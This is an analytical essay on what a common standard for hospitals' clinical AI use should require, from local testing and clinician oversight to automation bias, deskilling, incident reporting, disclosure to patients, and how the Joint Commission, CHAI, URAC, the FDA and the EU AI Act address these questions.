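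Serious errors may be rare, so measuring their rate can require reviewing many drafts. If reviewers find none in 300 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a hospital that produces 500 drafts a day would average five serious errors daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 drafts without a serious error.

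Much of the research does not use real clinical work. Bielick and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, in which only 5% used real patient data. They also describe a study of 2,400 real patient cases in which general-purpose models did not reliably order the right diagnostic tests or follow instructions, and gave different results when the researchers reworded the prompt. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Bielick and colleagues expect the failures to persist in newer models, but the study can't show that. Its design is still worth copying because it tested the steps of a diagnosis on real records instead of exam questions. The 2026 comparisons of OpenEvidence with general-purpose models did use real queries from clinicians, but the judges rated only the answers, not what clinicians did with them.

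In another experiment, Gu and colleagues removed essential information from medical questions and found that leading models could still answer them correctly. A hospital can run a similar quick check by deleting the key laboratory result from a record. If the model's advice stays the same, the model was probably not using that result.

Silent trials suit some uses of language models better than others. A hospital can generate discharge summaries in the background and compare them with the ones its doctors write, but it cannot test a chatbot this way because what a doctor asks next depends on the chatbot's last answer. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is probably a small supervised launch in which clinicians review a random sample of conversations.

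New model versions cause the most practical difficulty. If two clinicians each review 300 drafts at 10 minutes per draft, one round takes 100 hours, and a vendor may change the model several times a year. A standard could require vendors to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available while hospitals test the new one. Each hospital could run a fixed set of difficult cases on every new version, and do a full review only if those results changed or the tool took on a new task. The hospital would need to add new cases regularly, because a vendor that knew which cases were in the set could tune the model to pass them.

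Kelly's framework is mainly for tools that sort patients into categories, but Kelly sees early evidence that language models can estimate how likely their statements are to be correct. A hospital could test this by asking a model to attach a probability to each factual statement in a draft. If clinicians found that only 70% of the statements marked as 95% certain were correct, the hospital would know that doctors still need to check those statements.

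## What a common standard would need to say about human oversight and use

Even a tool that passes every test will sometimes be wrong, and hospitals usually count on clinicians to notice the errors. Hospital A depends on them most, because it starts using tools before it has local results. A standard that requires only that "a human reviews the output" would let each hospital decide what reviewing involves, and some kinds of review catch few errors.

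### How well clinicians catch a tool's errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

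Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the leading diagnosis alone. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still among physicians who read the bad advice.

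The trial was small and used written cases. Because no group worked without AI, the 14-point difference is between good and bad advice, and does not show that physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues that suggests they can. In that study, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when they were shown visual explanations.

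Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply to Qazi and colleagues that wrong AI advice has an effect similar to that of any bad information. They also argue that whether clinicians defer to a tool, scrutinize it or collaborate with it should depend on how well the tool and the clinician each perform. The first point is plausible, and the trial can't refute it because nobody received the same wrong advice from a human colleague. But a tool can repeat a mistake at every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's mistake usually affects a few patients. The second point would be hard for hospitals to apply, because few have measured their clinicians and their tools on the same cases.

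*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in June 2026, tested a possible remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors, this time for all participants. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a colored traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this additional information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

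The researchers tested both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion on the advice, not just a reminder to be careful. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they may be worse at spotting ChatGPT's natural errors if they tend to make the same ones.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors who is responsible improves their diagnoses. Licensed physicians in China diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam. They answered first, then saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two differed. A control group received no special instructions. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that physicians and AI developers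 shared responsibility equally. Physicians in a fourth group were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final answers correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 4 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to accuracy, which is a problem for hospitals that rely on a policy statement assigning responsibility. The reminder seems promising, but each group had only 24 physicians, the physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility, and reminders may lose their effect once staff have seen hundreds of them.

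Some details also call for caution. Liu and Wu filed their analysis plan in advance but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They describe simple randomization, but all four groups had exactly 24 physicians, which would happen only about once in 900 tries. The online platform may have filled the groups to a quota. Physicians in the equal-responsibility group changed their answers more often than the control group but were less accurate, which is odd if the advice was usually right. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

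The order in which people see the advice also matters. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customized GPT-4 with 70 US physicians. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but seeing the AI's analysis first gave better results on the final diagnosis and next steps.

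Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians who let it guide them usually benefited. In Qazi and colleagues' study, physicians who did the same performed worse. Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects clinicians from its mistakes but may also make them slower to accept its good advice. The best order therefore depends on how often the AI is right compared with the clinician, as Zwaan and colleagues' argument implies.

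### What "a human reviews it" has to specify

A reviewer can catch an error only by being right where the tool is wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this before they adopt a language model. Clinicians diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without help, the model diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators compare both with a reference standard. Their made-up example has 1,000 cases:

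| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model is wrong in 75 cases, and clinicians get 60 of those right. Even clinicians who never gave up a correct answer would catch only 80% of the model's errors, unless the disagreement led them to investigate further. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study gave up 14.4% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. If the clinicians here responded to advice at those rates, they would make about 96 wrong diagnoses, compared with 95 working alone and 75 for the model alone.

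If the two made errors independently, they would both be wrong in about seven cases instead of 15. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. But they calculate that even a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could run an audit that large. Counting the four kinds of cases is still worthwhile, because it shows the most a review could achieve.

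To get close to that maximum, reviewers need information that doesn't come from the tool. A doctor who reads only a drafted discharge summary can't tell that it leaves out a diagnosis, so the standard should require access to the underlying record. Amoei and colleagues also want clinicians to record their own judgment in every case before they see the model's. That suits a scan or a difficult diagnosis, but no nurse can make a separate judgment every time a sepsis score updates. For such tools, a hospital could collect independent judgments on a random sample of patients.

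If the tool is meant to check the clinician, it too needs independent information. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when the physician had already entered them. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should describe the patient without mentioning the suspected diagnosis.

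Checking also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so required extra effort. If comparing a discharge summary with the record takes five minutes, a doctor who signs 12 a day needs an hour a day for it. A hospital can look at how long drafts stay open before staff sign them, and if most are open for 20 seconds, it should not count the signature as a check.

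The reviewer must have enough skill to do the task without the tool. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. General training in AI does not replace knowledge of the specialty. Qazi and colleagues' first trial shows that their 20-hour course was not enough, though it does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

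Reviewers also need the authority to override the tool, and overriding should take no more effort than accepting. If nurses can accept an alert with one click but have to write a paragraph to dismiss it, many will accept it. Overriding also carries risks. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites a rollercoaster accident in England in which five people were seriously hurt after staff overruled a computerized safety system. The paper objects that guidelines usually tell clinicians they may override an AI system but not when they should. A standard can't list every situation that calls for an override, but it can require hospitals to tell staff where the tool is known to be weak.

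Finally, reviewers need to hear how their decisions turned out. A nurse who dismissed 20 sepsis alerts last month should learn whether any of those patients developed sepsis. She should also get results for the alerts she accepted. Otherwise, she might come to distrust her own judgment without learning anything about the tool's accuracy.

A clinician who lacks these things may still take the blame when something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a principle called *tracing*, under which a person is responsible for a system's behavior only if they understood the system and could influence it. A doctor with 20 seconds and no access to the record hardly meets that condition, so the hospital that designed the workflow should bear most of the responsibility.

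### When the clinician and the tool disagree

Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which is better.

Some philosophers think the doctor should defer to the system because it draws on far more cases than the doctor does. Pozzi and colleagues answer that the doctor has information the system lacks, such as how the patient looks and what the patient fears about the treatment. Others think the doctor should overrule the system, but then its advice would serve no purpose. Kempt and Nagel propose asking a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with an AI diagnosis. In this case the delay could be dangerous, and the second doctor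 might recommend yet another treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues instead ask why the doctor and the system disagree. The two may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently, or applied different values. Depending on the answer, the doctor might repeat a test, look for missing information, or choose a compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners. They conclude that no single protocol should cover every disagreement.

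When a clinician and an AI tool disagree, a standard shouldn't fix in advance whose judgment prevails, but it could fix some of the steps for resolving the disagreement. The clinician would first check whether the tool had correct and complete data, then look for anything that only one of them had taken into account, and record the reason for the final decision in a line or two. If a mistake could cause serious harm and there is time, a second clinician would assess the case before hearing either opinion. If there isn't time, the responsible clinician would decide, favoring an easily reversible action where one exists.

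Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to an independent second clinician. In their example, that means at least 140 of every 1,000 cases. This is probably too many for a busy department, so it seems better to reserve second opinions for serious cases. Where good evidence shows that a tool outperforms clinicians at a narrow task, a hospital could also make following the tool the default and ask clinicians to give a reason when they depart from it.

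Rules about disagreement don't catch cases where the clinician and the tool make the same mistake. Research cited by Pozzi and colleagues calls this *false confirmation*. The tool's agreement makes the clinician more confident in a wrong answer. In Amoei and colleagues' example, the two agree in 860 cases and are both wrong in 15 of them. A second clinician reviewing a random 100 of those agreements would expect to find about two errors. That is a lot of work for two errors, but it is one of the few ways to find them before a patient is harmed.

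### Which tasks and which tools

A hospital should say what each tool is for and what staff must not use it for. For a sepsis score, the hospital can set these limits mostly through the tool's settings, for example by turning off alerts in intensive care. A language model has no similar built-in limit. The hospital might let staff use it to draft discharge summaries and look up drug information, but not to calculate doses for children or decide whether a patient can go home.

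Staff will think of uses that appear on neither list. Hospital A would probably allow them until a problem appeared, and Hospital B would forbid them until someone had tested them. As with testing, a standard could apply A's rule to low-risk uses, such as rewording a leaflet that a nurse then reads, and B's rule to uses that could change a diagnosis or treatment.

A common standard also has to cover tools that nobody approved. Even if a hospital bans them, staff can open a chatbot on their own phones, and if they fear punishment they will hide both the use and any errors it causes. The hospital would probably do better to provide an approved alternative, decide quickly on requests for new tools, and protect staff who report their own mistakes. Some rules should still be strict. Staff should never enter identifiable patient information into a tool the hospital has no agreement with, and they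 should note in the record when a chatbot's answer influenced a decision.

### What to tell patients

*Putting explainable AI in context*, by Theunissen and Browning, includes an anecdote about a woman who had finished a grueling series of chemotherapy treatments. Her doctors told her that a machine learning system predicted a much lower risk of recurrence if she had another round. They pressed her to agree, but could not tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. She had to weigh the prediction against the misery of another round with no way to judge how reliable the prediction was.

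This is a single secondhand story, but it suggests a workable rule. When a tool's output is a substantial reason for a choice the patient has to make, the clinician should tell the patient so, explain how well the tool works for similar patients, and say whether they agree with it. A doctor who disagrees with the tool should normally mention that too. In the lung clot case, the patient should learn that the doctor and the system both found a clot but differ over the treatment.

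Telling patients about every risk score that runs in the background would make it harder for them to find the information they need. A general notice seems enough for a sepsis alert that sends a nurse to the bedside. But Theunissen and Browning worry about systems that help decide which patients get care first in an overstretched hospital, because patients may never learn that software affected their place in line. A hospital can't discuss such a system with each patient in an emergency, so it should disclose publicly that it uses one and let patients or their families ask for a person to review the decision. Staff should ask patients before turning on software that records conversations.

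### Training and loss of skill

Clinicians who let a tool do part of their work may get worse at that part. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that after doctors began to use AI routinely to spot growths, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

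The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to several letters. One of those letters, from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), argues that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

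A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

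| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors performed colonoscopies without AI during a period when they were using it for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is removed. If so, the loss would matter most to a hospital whose tool fails for a day. The Norwegian results are also imprecise, and for experienced doctors they are compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

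AI could help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the result.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule practice with the AI turned off, on real patients or in simulation. Both belong in a standard, though measuring is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI from each period, which is feasible for a department but not for one doctor. Practice without AI on real patients may also lead doctors to miss some growths. That risk was negligible for Norway's experienced doctors, who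 found no more growths with AI than without it, but the less experienced ones would do better to practice partly in simulation.

Clinicians need these skills to oversee AI as well as to work without it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise in examining tissue because nobody can oversee the software without it. Training should also cover the particular tool. Clinicians could work through a mix of cases that it got right and wrong, then see which of its errors they had accepted.

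### Reporting incidents and switching a tool off

Staff rarely notice the cases that a sepsis tool misses, so a hospital should have software look up the tool's score for every patient who develops sepsis. Staff reports are more useful for errors that a person can recognize, such as an invented finding in a drafted note.

A useful report includes the tool's version, its output, the data it had, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Staff should also report errors that someone caught in time, because those show how the tool fails before anybody is hurt. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Two reports in a month could mean two errors or 200, and a rise may only mean that staff have become more willing to report. Hospitals should also share reports with the vendor and one another, since an error that looks isolated at one hospital may be recurring at many others.

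Someone has to be able to act on the reports quickly. Amoei and colleagues would give named people the power to pause a tool and require them to order a new audit after a safety signal or a major version change. For a sepsis tool, any clinician could disregard the score for their own patient, and the shift lead could pause alerts on a ward, including at night. The committee would then decide within a few days whether to switch the tool back on. If the committee alone could pause it, a dangerous fault discovered on a Friday evening might continue until the next meeting.

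Pausing a tool can also harm patients, especially when staff have come to depend on it, so each hospital should write down how staff will work without it and have them rehearse the plan. Hospitals A and B may still disagree about how much evidence justifies a pause, but both can accept that a particular person must have the authority to order one and that staff must know who that person is.

### What hospitals should explain to clinicians

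Clinicians can't repeat a hospital's validation, so they need a reason to accept it. Theunissen and Browning argue that neither an accuracy score nor a technical account of one prediction is enough. A doctor may not know whether the score applies to the patients on the ward, and a list of the features that influenced a prediction is often more useful to engineers than to clinicians. They propose an *institutional explanation*, in which the people who design and deploy a tool tell clinicians why they can rely on it in practice. It covers what the tool is for, which clinicians helped design and test it, what values shaped its thresholds, where it is uncertain and when it will next be audited.

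An explanation of this kind can go out of date, so it should have an expiry date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a tool from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when hospitals had so little information. Eight months later, the original justification no longer held, because the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed and doctors knew much more.

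Theunissen and Browning place most of the duty on designers, but the hospital has to take on a share of it. A vendor can describe how it trained a sepsis model, but only the hospital can report that the model caught 60% of local cases, that it does worse in intensive care, and that the committee chose the threshold because it considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm. This information fits on one page, which a doctor can also use to answer a patient's questions. Hospital A would have to state on its page that it has no local results yet and tell staff what to watch for in the meantime.

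A reassuring page could also make clinicians less careful, and Theunissen and Browning give examples but no experimental evidence. Qazi and colleagues' second trial included a small part of such an explanation, the benchmark figure, but its effect can't be separated from that of the traffic light. A hospital could test its own page by giving it to half of its staff before a training exercise with planted errors, then comparing how many errors each half caught.

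### When no clinician reviews each output

Sepsis tools already work largely without review. In the earlier made-up example, 865 of 1,000 patients set off no alert, and usually nobody looks at their scores, although ten of these patients develop sepsis. This is tolerable because clinicians still examine them for other reasons. Tools that replace the examination are harder cases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a human *in the loop*, who approves each decision, from one *on the loop*, who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and one *over the loop*, who sets its goals and reviews its overall performance. Moving from the first arrangement to the others can be reasonable if a human's review of each decision adds little. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while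 GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. The result therefore does not justify leaving a real diagnosis to a model.

Evidence from actual screening is more relevant. Sánchez cites a study of 900 people with diabetes in which a system screened for eye damage without a specialist checking the images. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 of 1,000 patients had eye damage, it would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 patients without it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. The system may be a clear improvement for patients who would otherwise wait months for an examination or never have one, but worse than current care at a clinic where specialists already examine everyone promptly.

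The setting matters here as much as it does for sepsis. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for the same eye disease that was about 90% accurate on high-quality images. In clinics, where many images were blurry or badly lit, it performed much worse and sometimes couldn't read them, which made extra work for the nurses. A tool without a reviewer therefore has to detect the cases it can't handle and pass them to a person.

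The strongest trial of reduced human review is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan. Sánchez reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths or test screening without radiologists.

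For a tool that works without case-by-case review, the standard should require a prospective study of the tool running without a reviewer in a similar setting. The study should compare the tool with the care patients would otherwise get, including clinician review as it happens in practice. If the study shows that reviewers catch few of the tool's errors and introduce others, insisting on review would protect the hospital's reputation more than its patients. Hospital B's presumption should apply until that evidence exists, because no clinician would be checking for wrong outputs before they affect patients.

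After launch, the hospital still needs people to monitor the system. For example, specialists could re-examine 300 randomly chosen patients whom the eye-screening system has cleared. If 20% of screened patients have the disease and the system works as well as it did in the study, the specialists should find about 10 missed cases. If its sensitivity has dropped to 70%, they should find about 23. The hospital should decide beforehand how many missed cases would make it stop using the system. It should also tell patients that no clinician looks at their images unless they ask for one.

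## What existing standards settle and what they leave to each hospital

By the end of 2026, US hospitals could choose among several published standards for using AI. Two disagreements between Hospitals A and B help show how much these standards settle. When both hospitals have only the vendor's results for the sepsis tool, A wants to switch the alerts on and B wants a six-month silent trial. To settle this, a standard has to specify how much local testing must come before use. Later, local records at both hospitals show that the tool catches 52% of sepsis cases, and A wants to keep it while B wants to withdraw it. A standard can settle that disagreement only if it specifies how well the tool must perform.

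### The Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission (2026) launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification on June 1. The program is voluntary, and US hospitals and health systems can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. Its standards cover five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluating and validating safety, effectiveness and responsible use
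- transparency, education and training

The certificate applies to the organization. The Joint Commission does not validate or certify the tools it uses.

Hackensack Meridian Health, a system of 18 hospitals in New Jersey, was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certificate, which it announced on July 29, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. Its chief digital and information officer, Joel Klein, described the process in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. To qualify, a system must already have processes for responsible use, data protection, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. If it includes several organizations, one entity must govern AI for all of them. The Joint Commission specified which staff to speak with and which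 tools to assess, and examined how Hackensack Meridian evaluated its tools and scored their risks. The system received its certificate within three weeks.

A survey like this can show whether a hospital has an orderly way to judge tools, but hospitals can judge the same tool differently. Klein suggests that a hospital could score clinicians' concerns about a tool as 0 for none, 2 for moderate and 3 for serious, then add up the scores. Two moderate concerns would then count for more (4 points) than one serious concern (3 points). A hospital that thought one serious concern should stop a launch would need a different scheme. Klein says that deciding what to put on the checklist always involves "shades of gray".

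### Whether two certified hospitals could still disagree

The certification grew out of *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued in September 2025. CHAI's members include health systems, technology companies, academics and patient groups. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they would validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own setting. Hospitals should also make sure that tools are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data".

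This puts some pressure on Hospital A, which had planned to launch the sepsis tool without local results. But tuning a model is different from testing it, and the guidance sets no minimum number of cases. It calls for checking for bias before launch, but only "when possible". Hospital A could run the tool on a few hundred old records, compare the results for a few groups of patients and switch on the alerts the same month. Hospital B could run its silent trial, and both hospitals would be following the guidance.

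The guidance doesn't settle the second disagreement either. Under it, hospitals should test their tools regularly, check clinical tools more often than administrative ones, and report continuing errors to their leaders and the vendor, but it sets no pass mark. If A had decided in advance to withdraw the tool below 45% and B below 60%, then at 52% A would keep it and B would withdraw it. Each would be following its own written policy, and a surveyor would have no reason to fault either.

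Two certified hospitals could therefore hold opposite default presumptions, though they would probably behave more alike than before certification. Hospital A would have to test the tool regularly instead of waiting for staff to report failures, which removes much of the danger in its approach. Hospital B would have to keep checking the tool after its trial succeeded.

Hospitals should also report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organization that can share the lessons. These reports could warn B about a failure at A, but B could not use them to estimate the tool's sensitivity.

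### The Coalition for Health AI's playbooks

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* noted at the time that the 2025 guidance gave few specifics on how to carry out its principles. The Coalition for Health AI (2026) published the promised details on May 27 in governance playbooks covering eight areas, from AI policy to managing vendors. The playbooks, which more than 150 people contributed to, set out "baseline controls" that each hospital is supposed to interpret in its own context. The coalition's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) reports that the playbooks directly informed the Joint Commission's certification.

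The Coalition for Health AI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centers in New York, recommends two checks before any patient care depends on a tool. The hospital validates the tool's local performance "when applicable" and runs a silent evaluation on new patients, which does not carry that qualifier. It then tries the tool in a small pilot before deploying it widely. Of the US standards, this sequence comes closest to settling the first disagreement, and it favors Hospital B.

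How much it would change what A does depends on details the outline leaves open, such as the length of the evaluation. A hospital with 10 sepsis cases a month would see about five in two weeks. A tool that catches only half of all cases would still catch at least four of those five about 19% of the time. A could therefore run a silent evaluation and learn very little from it.

The coalition also offers a tool for rating risk as low, medium or high on several factors, including human review. The risk on this factor is low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and high if nobody does. Either rating seems defensible for the sepsis tool. A could rate it as low because a nurse examines each flagged patient before treatment begins. B could rate it as high because nobody reviews the scores of patients who set off no alert, which include the tool's most dangerous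 errors.

The same scale gives a hospital credit for having a reviewer, regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. A hospital might get a low rating, which is the favorable result, even if its doctor signs each draft after 20 seconds. The scale would work better if hospitals had to support a low rating by testing how many errors their reviewers catch.

### URAC and the national standard

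URAC, a nonprofit, accredits healthcare organizations. Its AI program has separate tracks for organizations that use AI and those that develop it, and *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026) lists the standards for each. Users must test and monitor AI systems in their own setting, verify that a system suits their patient population, train staff on its intended use and results, and disclose that they use AI. Developers must meet requirements on testing before deployment, drift, false findings and disclosing a system's limitations.

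URAC's user track is more explicit about local testing than the Joint Commission's guidance, so hospital A would find it harder to rely on the vendor's results indefinitely. But the track's list doesn't include a required sensitivity or number of cases, so hospital B could still want far more testing than A. The developer track could give both hospitals better information from an accredited vendor.

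URAC removes applicants' names before an independent board reviews their applications, so that a company's size or reputation doesn't affect the decision, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks* reported that the first accreditations went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx.

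URAC says on its website that this accreditation covers processes and governance and does not certify that an AI system is safe or effective. A hospital could easily get a different impression from Griffin's presentation, which promotes the accreditation as a way for hospitals to demonstrate that their AI tools are "safe, ethical and effective". URAC's disclaimer is the better guide, so a vendor's accreditation would not show Hospital A that the sepsis tool works.

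The United States also has a national standard, ANSI/HSI 2800:2025, which the Healthcare Standards Institute developed and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved in December 2025. It makes the board of directors responsible for overseeing AI and the chief executive accountable for how the organization governs it. Under the standard, hospitals should monitor tools for drift and safety problems, protect staff from relying too much on opaque tools, and give patients suitable ways to opt out. The standard covers the whole life of a tool, from development and purchase to monitoring, according to the catalogue entry for the Healthcare Standards Institute's *Healthcare Organization Management* (2025).

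This standard mainly establishes who is responsible. When a tool fails, a board that has accepted responsibility is less able to treat the failure as an IT problem. The standard would not stop A's board from approving an immediate launch or B's board from requiring a trial.

### The law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI tools as medical devices, but federal law exempts others. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyze medical images or signals and that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In the FDA's 2022 guidance, examples of devices included software that alerts staff when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis.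 The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, giving more leeway to software that makes a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The exemption assumes that a clinician who can review the reasons for a recommendation will not depend on it too much. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians trained to evaluate such advice still scored lower when it was flawed, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

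FDA authorization lets a company market a device for a particular use. It doesn't require a hospital to use the device or to test it first. Hospital A could treat authorization as good evidence that the tool works, while Hospital B could treat it as a reason to begin a local trial. The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance gives some support to Hospital B's approach, because it warns that even authorized tools can disrupt a hospital's workflow and lead to errors.

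The rules for generative AI are less settled. In October 2026, the American Hospital Association was still advising the FDA on "potential" frameworks for devices that use generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Many language models in hospitals draft notes or summaries and may not count as devices. For these, a hospital must rely mostly on its own tests and voluntary standards.

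Hospitals also need information from developers. Starting in January 2025, a federal rule required developers of certified record systems to give customers standard details about the predictive tools they supply, such as intended use, training data and any validation results. In December 2025, the federal office for health technology policy proposed removing the requirement. A hospital would therefore do better to require the information it needs in its contract than to rely on the rule.

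Griffin reports that 38 states enacted AI measures in 2025, and warns of a patchwork in which different laws apply even within one community. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, describes private groups as trying to set limits on AI while federal regulation lags. The standards filling this gap are voluntary for hospitals.

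### The European Union and the World Health Organization

The EU's AI Act puts more duties on the hospital itself. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
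- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if it appears to be unsafe
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that date to August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, the duties do not yet bind hospitals at the end of 2026.

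The Act would change how A and B use the sepsis tool more than whether they use it. Both would need a trained person with the authority to override it, which is stricter than anything in the Joint Commission's guidance on reviewing outputs. The provider has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the Act gives no figure. A could switch the tool on once the provider had met its obligations, and B could wait, since the Act does not require a hospital to use a tool it has bought.

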